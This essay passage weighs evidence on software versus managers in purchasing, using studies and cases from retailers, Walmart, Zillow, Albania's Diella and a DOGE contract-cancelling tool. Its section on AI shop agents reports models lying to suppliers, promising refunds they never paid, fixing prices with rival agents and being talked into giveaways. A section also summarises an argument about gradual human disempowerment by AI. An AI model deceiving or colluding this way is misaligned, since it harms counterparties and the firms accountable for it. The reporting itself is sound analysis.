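Bainbridge also proposed remedies. Alarms should draw attention to rare events, automatic systems should fail obviously, and where people must check the details, the computer should use methods they can follow, even if other methods are more efficient. Supporters of the division can add that a buyer needs to judge whether a shortage still costs nine times as much as a surplus, not to forecast better than the software, and she may well know more about those costs than the software does. But she can judge the ratio only if it appears on her screen. If she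 sees just a supplier, a quantity and a price, she can only check whether the order looks acceptable.

People don't always defer to machines, either. *Algorithm Aversion Among United States Military Academy Cadets* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) treats premature distrust of software as a danger alongside excessive trust. Distrust keeps people involved, but a reviewer who rejects good recommendations isn't exercising better judgement than one who accepts everything. Experiments on reviewers have to measure both errors.

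### Skill fades

Bainbridge observed that physical skills deteriorate without use and that people recall knowledge more easily when they use it often. An experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may therefore have lost some of his skill by the time he has to take over. He also takes over when something unusual has gone wrong and he needs more skill than normal. She reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills.

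Bainbridge's remedy was practice, either by running the plant manually for a short period in each shift or by using a simulator. A hospital could similarly have its buyers place one order in twenty themselves and rehearse the loss of a major supplier once a year. She pointed out that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training, because operators so rarely have a reason to intervene, but a finance director will find that budget easy to cut.

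Another reply is that some skills aren't worth keeping. In the Dutch experiments on purchasing, experienced managers predicted problems no better than students, so a hospital may lose little if its buyers forget how to forecast. Whether the loss matters then depends on whether judgement is a separate skill from forecasting. A buyer learns how much harm a shortage does partly by living through one, when she has to phone the wards and hear which operations they have postponed. If software handles all the ordinary orders, her successor may set the ratio without that experience. But surgeons and nurses know what a shortage does without ever having placed an order, and the hospital could ask them. Studies of lost skills need to measure forecasting and judgement separately, because losing the ability to forecast may be harmless.

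### Rivals who skip review gain

An organisation could solve all these problems and still lose to a competitor that doesn't try. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state bit by bit, without any AI system seizing power. According to the paper, all three serve people fairly well because they need people to work, buy, pay taxes and staff the institutions. As AI replaces people in those roles, they have less reason to do so.

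They list the choice of suppliers among the decisions that firms may increasingly hand to AI. Firms that keep strict human oversight would be at a disadvantage, and might become uncompetitive, because software would eventually decide better and faster. Competition would also speed up the loss of skill, because firms and workers who expect software to take over a task have less reason to invest in learning it, even before the software is good enough. Governments face similar pressure from rival states and from the prospect of cheaper administration.

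Competition may eliminate human review even when review is worth paying for. Suppose two distributors each place 100,000 orders a year, and one reviews every order at €8 each, or €800,000 a year. Unreviewed software makes one disastrous purchase every ten years on average, which costs €20 million, and a reviewer would catch it half the time. Review therefore saves an average of €1 million a year, more than it costs. But in about nine years out of ten, the distributor without reviewers makes €800,000 more, and it may use that advantage to undercut its rival and drive it out of business before a disastrous purchase occurs.

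Lenders, insurers and regulators can correct for this. A law that requires every distributor to review large orders removes the advantage of skipping the review, much as compulsory audits do. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that such laws would be enough, because regulation lags behind the technology and firms that profit from automation can use the money to influence the rules. A public hospital faces less pressure because no rival will put it out of business, though a tight budget can have the same effect.

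The argument also depends on the software continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two scenarios of this kind, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption that such accounts share. Suppose one order in 100 contains a mistake that costs €2,000, and reviewers catch half of these mistakes. Review then saves €10 per order and costs €8, so the careful firm wins. If better software halves the error rate, review saves only €5 per order and the careful firm loses. If progress stalled at the higher error rate, competition would favour firms that keep their reviewers.

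Kulveit and colleagues are arguing about the future, and they offer little direct evidence that purchasing works this way now. They acknowledge that individual people still guide most economic activity. They suggest ways to track a change, including the share of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI and the amount of money that AI spends unsupervised. A purchasing department could measure the second fairly easily.

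### Software may learn the judgement too

The division of work assumes that software can't supply the judgement. Agrawal and colleagues wrote in 2019 that, apart from rudimentary experiments in closed environments, an AI had no way to work out what people value. Software might do so by running the stock formula backwards. If a manager always orders 1,256 boxes when the forecast has a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 200, the software can infer that she considers a missing box nine times as bad as a spare one, and can then place the order without her.

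Agrawal and colleagues suggest that when better prediction leads people to use more judgement, it may also create opportunities to study that judgement and program it. If so, leaving judgement to people could help software take it over, because every recorded override is an example the software can learn from.

An order does not by itself show how a manager weighs a shortage against a surplus. A manager who orders 1,100 boxes may think a shortage is about 2.2 times as bad as a surplus, or she may distrust the forecast or be repeating last year's order out of habit. More examples help with routine orders, but a hospital may decide only once a decade whether to hold a six-month reserve. A language model could suggest a shortage cost without any record of the manager's choices, by drawing on what people have written about hospitals. This is a useful starting point, but the manager then reviews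 the judgement as well as the order, with the same temptation to accept it.

People who want software to decide welcome judgement that the software has learned, if it leads to better results. In Weizenbaum's view, even software that perfectly copied a manager's preferences would be calculating, and the manager would still not have made the choice herself.

### The facts in dispute

The three views make different predictions about what happens when organisations buy and plan with software.

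| Point of fact | Software should decide | People should judge | People will not keep the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does software get better results once all costs count? | Yes, for most repeated decisions | Yes for prediction, less often for whole decisions | Often enough for its use to spread |
| How much of the work needs judgement that nobody can specify in advance? | Little | A good deal, especially in strategy | Less each year, as organisations encode more |
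| Do reviewers correct bad recommendations? | Too rarely to justify checking every order | Yes, if they can see and question the costs behind them | Less and less as approval becomes a habit |
| Does strategic judgement depend on practice with routine decisions? | It matters little if results are good | No, or a little practice is enough | Yes |
| Do organisations that skip review do better? | Yes, because review costs more than it saves | Not once rare, large losses count | Yes, even when review is worth its cost |
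| Can software learn what outcomes are worth? | Often | Only for familiar choices | Well enough for people to stop asking |

Few writers hold all the positions in a column. Bainbridge thought good design and training could keep operators capable, and Goldfarb and Lindsay would automate much of logistics. The answers may also differ between a weekly glove order and a decision to depend on one country's factories, so evidence about one does not settle the other.

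Weizenbaum's objection is not in the table because no trial could settle it. Someone who believes that a person should weigh a delayed operation against money will still believe it even if software turns out to make decisions that people regret less often.

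## Whether software buys and plans better than managers

Retailers have produced some of the best evidence on whether software outperforms the people who can overrule it. A chain with thousands of shops can follow the software in some, let managers decide in others, and compare the profits. The evidence is weaker for negotiation, where most figures come from companies that use or sell the software, and for AI agents, which researchers have tested mainly in simulations and small shops.

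### Merchants who could overrule the software

Kesavan and Kushwaha's *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020) reports a test at a car parts retailer. Software recommended removing certain parts from certain shops. Merchants, the employees who decide what the shops stock, could override these recommendations. For each of about 4,400 parts, the retailer followed the software in a random 15% of the shops concerned and the merchant in the rest. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. Both groups of shops faced the same choice about the same part, so the merchants' worse results were not due to harder products.

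The overrides raised profit on parts whose sales were still growing, however, and lowered it on mature and declining parts. This is probably because a part for a recent car model has a short sales record, while the merchant may know how many of those cars will soon need repairs. The merchant has little to add to the sales record of a part that has sold for fifteen years.

A later experiment at a spare parts chain had the opposite overall result. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, report that profitability was 4.92% higher when merchants could change the demand forecast than when the software ran alone. The merchants changed only the forecast, and an algorithm still used it to set stock levels. This result counts against the view of the economists who want software to predict and people to judge, because these merchants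 helped partly by improving the prediction.

The two experiments don't show whether people should correct forecasts and leave the final decision alone, because they differed in other ways too and neither assigned merchants at random to one kind of override or the other. Their results for growing products were consistent. In the 2025 experiment, the mean squared error of the forecasts for those products was 5.98 without the merchants' input and 2.35 with it, after scaling for the number of shops. For established products, it was about 2.25 either way.

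The merchants also did better on products that earned more. Kesavan and colleagues ranked 17,476 products by the gross margin each had earned in the previous year. The top tenth accounted for 66% of the total gain from the merchants' changes, and the top fifth for 97%. In three of the lower-margin tenths, the changes reduced profit. Letting merchants change only the top 30% would have made the total gain about 7% larger. That estimate uses the same data that revealed the pattern, so another chain should expect less. Still, there were only 24 merchants, or one for about 730 products, and they changed the forecast for about four in five established products whether the margin was high or low. They would probably have done better to leave the forecasts for most low-margin products alone.

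The appendix to the paper also shows how someone with useful knowledge can make a forecast worse. Every change a merchant makes adds some noise of its own, so

variance of the new error = variance of the software's error + variance of the changes + 2 × covariance of the changes with the software's error

The covariance is negative when merchants cut forecasts that are too high and raise forecasts that are too low. Its magnitude must exceed half the variance of the changes for the merchants to remove more noise than they add. At this chain, the changes added 2,361 to the error variance and the covariance term subtracted 4,130, so the error variance fell by about 1,768. Merchants who knew a little less but changed the forecasts just as much could have made them less accurate.

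### Which adjustments to a forecast help

Most firms that forecast demand let people adjust the forecasts. In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies. The adjustments improved accuracy on average in three of them. Large adjustments tended to help more than small ones, which often made forecasts worse. Lowering a forecast helped much more often than raising it.

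*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier working paper from the same project, describes the four companies in more detail. Three are manufacturers that forecast monthly, and the fourth is a retailer that forecasts weekly. Software produced a forecast for each product, and staff from forecasting, marketing, production and sales then met to agree the final number. The manufacturers changed between 61% and 92% of their forecasts, and the retailer changed 8% to 14%, depending on the product group. In this table, the error is the average gap between forecast and sales, as a percentage of sales.

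| Companies | Adjustment | Error before | Error after | Moved in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers | Up | 29.1% | 39.6% | 34.4% |
| Manufacturers | Down | 46.9% | 26.6% | 28.3% |
| Retailer | Up | 32.1% | 64.9% | 50.6% |
| Retailer | Down | 40.9% | 28.5% | 20.5% |

When the retailer's staff raised a forecast, they moved it in the wrong direction about half the time and doubled the average error. The manufacturers' increases typically helped a little, reducing the median error from 20.2% to 17.6%, but some very large mistakes outweighed this benefit on average.

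Small adjustments were less reliable because people tend to make them when they have little information. Among the retailer's smaller increases, 36% moved the forecast in the right direction, compared with 61% of the larger ones. A planner who has heard about a large promotion has a reason to make a large change, but a 4% increase may be a reaction to last month's random variation.

At the retailer, assuming that next week's sales would equal last week's was more accurate on average than either the software's forecasts or the adjusted ones. Fildes and colleagues suggest that staff may have been reacting to a poor forecast rather than to news about the market. A firm whose managers constantly override the software should therefore check the software before blaming the managers.

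Another possible explanation for the increases is that buyers who fear running out raise the forecast to be safe, though the forecasters in the study told the researchers that they were aiming for accuracy. A buyer should add that margin to the order, as the stock formula does, and not to the forecast. If she raises the forecast and the software then adds its own safety stock, the firm pays for extra stock twice to cover the same risk.

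More data have made the case for adjusting software forecasts look weaker. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of products. They found little evidence that forecasters made good use of information the software lacked, and some evidence that they responded to irrelevant cues. Correcting the adjusted forecasts for known bias did improve them, which suggests that a firm can get some of the benefit of people's adjustments if software then corrects them.

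Incentives explain some of the harm managers do to forecasts. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* reports that managers at a large retailer improved on predictive models when there was little past data or conditions were uncertain, but did harm when they gave in to pressure from others with a stake in the forecast. For instance, a supplier paid on delivery gains from an optimistic forecast even if the goods never sell. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* mentions selling on consignment as a remedy. The supplier is then paid only for what the shop sells, so it has no reason to push the forecast up.

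Managers can also undo a good recommendation by ordering at the wrong time. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) describes store managers who kept postponing orders the system recommended and rushed to order when it recommended none. Looking only at order quantities would miss this, even though a late order can leave a shelf as empty as a small one.

### Walmart's negotiations with suppliers

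Large companies typically negotiate with the fifth of their suppliers that receives most of their money, and offer the others standard terms. Walmart began using a chatbot from a company called Pactum to negotiate with some of them. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation* explains that before such a system negotiates, managers and buyers choose the suppliers and define the trades they would accept, such as a lower price in return for earlier payment, or 60 days' notice in place of a right to cancel at will. The chatbot then negotiates without the buyer, presenting the alternatives to a person at the supplier, who can make a counteroffer.

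The chatbot can run 2,000 negotiations at once, but it can agree only to trades that someone at Walmart has approved in advance. MIT Sloan Management Review describes its results as deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always lead to the same result. A language model free to make its own concessions would be a different and riskier product, so we can infer little about one from Walmart's results.

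*How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues, *Harvard Business Review*, 2022) reports Walmart's early results with the chatbot. Walmart first tried it with 89 suppliers in Canada, hoping to reach agreement with 20% of them. The company reached agreement with 64%, saved 1.5% on average and got more time to pay. After it extended the programme to other countries, 68% of suppliers agreed and the average saving was 3%. If the 3% covers only completed deals, the saving across all the suppliers Walmart approached was about 2%.

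Later figures are higher. Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*, from 2023, repeats Pactum's figure of 3%, while MIT Sloan Management Review gives average savings of 7% to 10% for the same year. The programme had expanded to larger suppliers and more countries by then, which may explain some of the difference. Pactum now claims, in *Indirect procurement Run autonomously*, an average saving of 11% when several suppliers compete and 5.2% with only one.

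All these figures come from Walmart, Pactum or researchers who worked closely with them. Michael DeWitt, who co-wrote the 2022 article, ran strategic sourcing at Walmart. Nobody has published an experiment that assigned similar suppliers at random to the chatbot or to a human buyer. Vendors may also have a reason to measure savings generously. At Genuine Cable Group, an American company that was preparing a chatbot in 2023, the software provider takes its fees out of the savings.

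Choosing a baseline is difficult even for an honest firm. Suppose a supplier cuts its price by 3% in return for payment 30 days earlier. If the buyer's cost of capital is 6% a year, paying early costs about 0.5%, so the real saving is about 2.5%. If a supplier was about to raise prices by 2% and the buyer persuades it not to, that is a saving too, but the accounts won't show it.

Competition may account for more of the savings than negotiating skill. Companies also use electronic auctions, in which suppliers bid online and can see where they rank. Maersk, the Danish shipping company, saved 7% to 8% compared with manual negotiation by using several automated methods, including auctions and a chatbot. Walmart has had up to 150 suppliers in a single auction lasting about two hours. Walker's Shortbread, a Scottish baker with five procurement specialists, doubled the number of qualified suppliers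 for some ingredients when it started holding auctions. A good human buyer with twice as many bidders would probably have got a lower price too. Pactum reports savings about twice as high for competed purchases as for single-supplier deals, which fits this explanation, although the purchases may differ in other ways.

The software still deserves credit if the competition would not have happened without it. DeWitt told MIT Sloan Management Review that an auction of that size would take a buyer months in person. Walmart's experience also supports this argument about attention, since many of these suppliers had never been able to negotiate with the company before. In follow-up surveys, 67% of suppliers found the system easy to use and 83% liked being able to make a counteroffer.

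Harm to supplier relationships is harder to measure. A teaching case from the Thunderbird School of Global Management reports that Walmart and Maersk gained efficiency but had trouble maintaining these relationships. A supplier that resents its treatment may agree to the price but put its other customers first in a shortage, and a survey taken just after the deal would not reveal this.

Companies have since delegated more. Revilla and Saenz (2025) report in *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* that Walmart lets AI agree replenishment terms for frequently bought, low-margin items without human approval. At Maersk, a person still approves the final agreement. Nobody has published a comparison of the two approaches, so it is unclear whether Maersk's approvals prevent enough mistakes to be worth their cost.

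### Zillow's houses

Zillow, an American property website, started buying houses in 2018 through a business called Zillow Offers. It estimated what a house would sell for, made the owner a cash offer, did repairs and put the house back on the market. In February 2021 it began using its published automatic estimate, the Zestimate, as an opening offer for some houses.

In November 2021 Zillow Group announced that it would close its house-buying business. Michigan Public (2021) reported that the company had bought 9,680 houses in the third quarter and sold 3,032. Zillow wrote down the value of its houses by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get. That equals about $31,000 for each house it bought that quarter. The company predicted another $240 million to $265 million of losses in the fourth quarter and decided to cut a quarter of its staff.

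Rich Barton, Zillow's chief executive, blamed the unpredictability of house prices, which he said "far exceeds what we anticipated". According to ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*, the company had found prices too hard to forecast more than about six months ahead and concluded that the business would need too much capital.

An uncertain forecast is especially expensive for a firm that buys houses, because sellers choose which offers to accept. Suppose every house is worth $300,000 and the software is equally likely to value it $20,000 too high or $20,000 too low. If 60% of owners accept the high offers and 20% accept the low ones, then out of 100 offers of each kind the firm buys 60 houses at too high a price and 20 at too low a price. It overpays by an average of $10,000 per house, even though its valuations are right on average.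 If the errors double, so does the overpayment. A hospital that forecasts its demand for gloves doesn't have this problem, because the manufacturer charges the same price whatever the forecast.

Two weeks before Barton gave his explanation, Zillow had paused its purchases and blamed a shortage of workers and builders to repair the houses (Fortune, 2021). The two explanations are compatible, because if repairs delay a sale from four months to eight, Zillow has to forecast twice as far ahead, into the period where it found its forecasts unreliable.

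Management may also have been at fault. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2021 that Zillow had raised its offers that year to win more houses and catch up with a rival, in a push known inside the company as Project Ketchup. If so, the prices Zillow paid included an amount that people had added to the software's estimates. Management also seems to have bought too fast, since the company was buying three houses for each one it sold, according to the quarterly figures. Even a firm with a poor forecast can protect itself by offering less or buying fewer houses, and both are judgements about how much risk to take.

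Zillow's rival Opendoor, which also priced houses with software, stayed in business in 2021 but lost more than a billion dollars in 2022, when the market turned. That weakens the claim that Zillow's managers were uniquely reckless. Settling the dispute would require comparing the price the software proposed for each house with the price Zillow paid. If the software's own prices would have lost nearly as much, Barton is right. If most of the loss came from the amounts Zillow added to those prices, the decision to grow was more to blame than the forecast.

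### AI agents as buyers

Walmart's and Zillow's software each did one narrow task. AI agents can look for suppliers, write to them, set prices and order stock, so they can make mistakes at any of these steps.

In 2025, the AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI agents, let a language model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month (*Project Vend*, 2025). The model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was good at finding suppliers of unusual products and adapted to customers' requests, but the shop lost money. The model told customers to send money to an account that did not exist, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and let staff talk it into discounts. It also passed up a customer's offer of $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online.

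The companies ran a second phase later that year with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and opened shops in other cities. They gave the agent better records of its stock and costs, made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them, and added another agent as its manager. The shops mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic credited much of the improvement to the checks. The manager agent approved most requests for discounts and refunds. Because the model and the procedures changed together, the project can't show how much each contributed.

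Simulations can be repeated more often. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs gave models $500 and a simulated vending machine to run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with about $2,200 on average, compared with about $840 for the one person who tried. But in its worst run it finished with less than it started with, and every model had runs in which it misread a delivery date or forgot an order and never recovered. The worst run matters as much as the average to a firm that would run the agent only once.

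A harder version, Vending-Bench 2, runs for a simulated year and again starts with $500. Gemini 3 Pro ended with about $5,500 on average in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 with about $8,000 in February 2026. The best models made a profit over the year, but far less than the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimated a good strategy could earn.

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested how agents choose products on a simulated shopping website by varying each product's position, price, rating and labels. As in the earlier test of shopping agents, position had a large effect, and models differed in the position they preferred. Agents avoided products labelled as sponsored and favoured endorsed ones. Small changes to a product's description could also substantially increase its seller's market share. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft researchers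 had customer agents deal with business agents and found that every model they tested strongly favoured the first proposal it received. Answering quickly gave a seller 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality.

Newer models have largely stopped losing track of long tasks. Agents also sell below cost less often, although that took better records and compulsory checks as well as better models. Giving in to people was still a problem at the end of 2025. When the *Wall Street Journal* had one of the agents run a vending machine in its newsroom, journalists persuaded it to give away its stock, and it bought a games console and a live fish.

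The preference for a particular position or for the first offer may be easier to correct from outside the agent. A hospital can shuffle the bids to reduce the effect of position, and it can stop rewarding speed by collecting every bid before showing any to the agent. The hospital can't do much about a bias it hasn't discovered, and because biases differ between models, it would have to test again after each update.

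More capable models have also engaged in misconduct that weaker ones mostly did not. Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6, told to maximise its bank balance, lied to suppliers about its dealings with other firms and promised refunds that it did not pay. In a version with competing vending machines, it arranged prices with its rivals. Judged by its balance alone, it was the best buyer so far, but a real company could be sued for the same conduct.

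### When delegation works

Whether software buys and plans better than managers depends on how often the decision repeats, how soon the firm learns whether it was right, how stable the market is, and how much a mistake costs.

When a firm makes the same kind of decision many times, software has a record to learn from and the firm can check how well the software does. The car parts retailer made such decisions thousands of times, so it could discover that its merchants' overrides lost money. People did better than the software where the record was short, as with growing products. Firms can also go wrong by treating different decisions as repeats of one another, as when two houses on the same street look alike in the data but one smells of damp.

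Slow feedback is dangerous mainly because purchases continue in the meantime:

purchases made before the first result = purchases per month × months until the result

Zillow was buying about 3,200 houses a month. If the company needed six months to learn what a house would sell for, it would have bought about 19,000 before it could check the first month's prices. A hospital that orders gloves every week and receives them in ten days learns of a mistake after one or two more orders. A firm can shorten the wait by tracking early signs, such as how many buyers visit a house in its first week on sale, but it needs to test those signs too.

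A firm can use last year's mistakes as a fair guide to next year's only while the market is stable. When the market becomes unstable, the firm may not notice that its software has become less accurate until it has lost money, and the errors tend to go in the same direction. Errors in the estimates for 1,000 houses mostly cancel out if they have unrelated causes, but if the whole market falls by 5%, the firm loses money on all the houses at once. People do not necessarily do better in such a market. Managers at the large retailer improved on the models when conditions were uncertain, but many planners in the forecasting studies simply expected sales to rise.

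Low stakes can make up for weakness in the other conditions. Walmart had little experience negotiating with its smallest suppliers and could not know how they would react, but each contract was small and the chatbot could only offer terms that managers had approved. The worst likely result was a bad deal on a minor purchase. If software can repeat the same mistake thousands of times, though, the firm needs to limit the total it can commit before results come in, as well as the spending on each purchase. For Zillow, a cap of 3,000 unsold houses would have stopped purchases within about a month at that summer's pace, whatever the software predicted.

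## Governments that used AI to choose suppliers and cancel spending

A government can award a poor contract or cancel a useful one without the mistake showing in its accounts, whereas a firm that buys badly eventually loses money, as Zillow did. Outsiders therefore have to work out what a government did from court filings, leaked code and ministers' speeches. For three cases since 2025, these records are good enough to distinguish what officials announced from what the software did, and to show who made the decisions. Albania promised that an AI minister would award its public contracts. In the United States, employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body that Elon Musk ran at first, used language models to pick out contracts and grants to cancel.

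### Albania's AI minister

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped people obtain official documents on e-Albania, the Albanian government's website for public services. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama gave it the title of minister. He said that it would manage and award all public tenders, and that these would be completely free of corruption, according to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*. The government gave no details of how people would supervise Diella.

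Rama also made a much smaller promise, though most of the world's press reported the larger one. El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa* quotes him as saying that the government was delegating only the fast processing of data to Diella, not final decisions, which would make Diella a decision-support tool.

Two presidential decrees made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. According to El País (Uruguay)'s *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, Diella received no building, staff or budget. When 39 opposition deputies challenged the decrees, the Constitutional Court rejected their request in October 2026 and published its reasons in November. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) reports that the court described Diella as an AI platform without legal personality and found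 that the decrees had not appointed it to the cabinet. Albania has therefore never legally had an AI minister. The court also held that a technological tool cannot transfer or replace a power the law gives to an official, according to 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën* (2026). Rama probably could not have kept his larger promise without changing the law.

Official and press accounts differ on when AI will enter Albanian procurement. In a March 2026 speech carried by NOA's *Rama* (2026), Rama said the reform should be complete in 2027. In September 2026 the head of the Public Procurement Agency, Reida Kashta, told the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network that the project was still in development and that officials had only just drafted its technical specifications. The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, was aiming for the autumn of the following year, according to the government announcement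 *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike* from the Media and Information Agency. But on 7 October 2026 Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* (2026) reported her as saying that use would start "within autumn", which most readers would take to mean autumn 2026.

The later date is much more likely. In November 2026 Rama said that the government was ready to start building the new electronic procurement system, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. Diella had therefore almost certainly not evaluated any tenders by then, and 2027 is the earliest credible date for it to do so. Its usage figures also support the later date, because the more than 3 million interactions and 160,000 documents reported in 24 Ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* all come from its work on e-Albania.

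The plan Rama presented in November leaves decisions to people. Software will assemble a file on each business from more than 40 public registers, so bidders will no longer have to collect certificates. Rama said Diella would also oversee drafting technical specifications, calculating price ceilings and evaluating bids. A second system, Gjoni, will join it. Albeu's *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created* reports that Rama also dropped an earlier idea of keeping the process closed inside Diella, and that anyone with concerns will be able to check it by hand.

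Collecting certificates is sensible to automate because it saves bidders money and might attract more of them. It is unclear from the rest of the plan how much the official will decide. If software shapes the specification, the price ceiling and the scores, the official who signs the award is in much the same position as the hospital buyer who finds a finished order in her queue.

Meanwhile, prosecutors had begun to investigate AKSHI, the agency that built Diella. They put its director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy under house arrest, and accuse them of rigging tenders for a criminal group. By August 2026 prosecutors had charged both but not indicted anyone, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). Courts had ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property, vehicles and cash. The contracts for developing Diella are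 not among the suspect tenders, and there is no sign that anyone used Diella to commit fraud.

The allegations still matter for the argument that software reduces corruption, because they describe methods that a ranking formula would not detect. Prosecutors suspect that somebody kidnapped a technology entrepreneur in 2025 and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew his appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. A formula can rank only the bids it receives. Suppose a fair price for a computer system is €1 million, and three firms that have agreed in advance bid €1.3 million, €1.4 million and €1.5 million. The formula will correctly pick the cheapest bid, the state will overpay by €300,000, and an inspector who reruns the ranking will find no error.

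Kayser-Bril, in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, argues that the software could even make collusion safer for officials. Those who favour a bidder normally risk leaving evidence, but they could tamper with the code or training data of a system that nobody can audit, then blame the result on the software. Rama's offer of manual checks partly addresses this risk, provided somebody independent of the government and AKSHI keeps the records.

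Albania can still provide a useful test, because it has figures from before the software arrived. Rama says that negotiated procedures without a public notice fell from 31% of the total in 2012 to 2.4% last year, and that 23% of contracts had only one bidder in 2025, compared with 32.3% in the European Union. Albania achieved this without Diella, so the government can't later credit the software for it. If the single-bidder share falls well below 23% after 2027 and prices fall too, supporters of delegation will have some evidence. A lower share would not be enough by itself, because three colluding firms count as three bidders, and AKSHI allegedly rigged its tenders while Albania's national indicators looked better than the EU average.

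Albania has not yet tested any of the three views about delegation. The government backed away from its first promise, which fits the view that software should inform and officials should judge, but it did so before it had any results to learn from. Once the system is running, the informative measure will be how often officials depart from its scores. If they almost never do, outsiders will need to know whether the scores were good or the officials had stopped checking them.

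### Contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs

In February 2025, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to review their contracts and grants within 30 days. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs 170 hospitals and nearly 1,200 clinics for veterans. It has about 76,000 contracts, so it would have had to review more than 2,500 a day. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in health care or government, joined the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) team at the VA on 17 March. The next day he wrote a tool to review the contracts, using AI to help write the code. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, obtained the code and the list of contracts the tool had flagged, and published its findings that June.

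The tool gave an older OpenAI language model the first 10,000 characters of each contract, which ProPublica puts at about 2,500 words. The model extracted details such as the contract number and total value in a first pass, and in a second it classified the contract as "munchable" or not, Lavingia's word for one that the department could cancel. OpenAI already sold models that could process more than 50 times as much text, but Lavingia said he had to use one that the VA had under contract. The opening pages of a government contract contain little more than summary information, so the model often classified a contract without the text describing what the supplier was supposed to do.

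Lavingia told the model to spare contracts that directly supported patient care. He told it to flag contracts for work that VA staff could do themselves, for "soft services", and for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). He didn't define DEI or say what made a consultant necessary. The model had no information about which contracts the law required or how hospitals depended on them. It flagged part of the department's own purchasing system, and it flagged internet service for VA offices because that was several layers removed from treating patients. It also flagged more than 500 contracts on the grounds that staff could take over the work, although the VA had a hiring freeze and was planning to cut about 80,000 jobs.

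A contract could also be labelled munchable because the model had no information about it. In one case the model marked every field "not found" and still called the contract munchable, because it found no evidence of direct clinical support. The contract paid for maintenance of ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. The model had no instruction to ask for the rest of the document, as a careful clerk would have done.

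The VA needed to decide how sure it should be before cancelling anything. If p is the probability that the department doesn't need a contract, cancelling is worthwhile only if

p × saving > (1 − p) × harm

where the harm is the net cost of losing a contract that the department does need. This rearranges to

p > harm / (saving + harm)

If a maintenance contract costs $100,000 and losing it when it is needed would do $900,000 of net harm, the department should cancel only if it is more than 90% sure the contract is unnecessary. If the harm were also $100,000, it would need to be only more than 50% sure. Lavingia's instructions contained no such comparison. The only corrections for past mistakes that ProPublica found in them were for contracts the model had failed to flag, and Lavingia recalled that a colleague had probably complained that an earlier version was not aggressive enough. Each such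 correction lowers the level of certainty needed to cancel, without anyone having to decide what that level should be.

The model also got contract values wrong. It listed about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, or more than $37 billion in total, although some were worth as little as $35,000. It sometimes used an outdated version of a contract or copied an irrelevant number from the page. The correct values were in a public database, USASpending, which a short conventional program could have searched. Lavingia said VA staff later corrected these errors. They were easy to spot because 1,100 contracts are very unlikely to have the same value, but a plausible, incorrect reason for calling a service unnecessary is much harder to notice in a long list.

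Lavingia said that he gave VA employees a list with the munchable contracts at the top, and that the department ended no contract without human review. He told ProPublica, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says." The VA described several levels of review by contracting officials, senior leaders and the specialists responsible for each contract. But VA employees told ProPublica that they couldn't see who made the final decision. Before Lavingia arrived, DOGE had sometimes given staff only hours to defend a contract, and an internal email limited each defence to 255 characters, or roughly 40 words. Nobody has published records showing how long reviewers had once they received the tool's list, but if they worked under the same limits, they would have struggled to explain why a hospital needs its ceiling lifts inspected.

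It is also uncertain how many cancellations resulted from the tool, which flagged more than 2,000 contracts. VA officials said they had cancelled nearly 600 contracts in total, while Democratic members of the Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs counted 655, as ProPublica reported. ProPublica confirmed that at least two dozen of the flagged contracts were among those cancelled, including one to maintain a gene sequencing device for cancer research and another to help measure and improve nursing care. Good Morning America's *VA begins reversing contract cancellations that support medical care, facilities* describes the department reversing some other cancellations before Lavingia had written the tool, so those can't have come from it.

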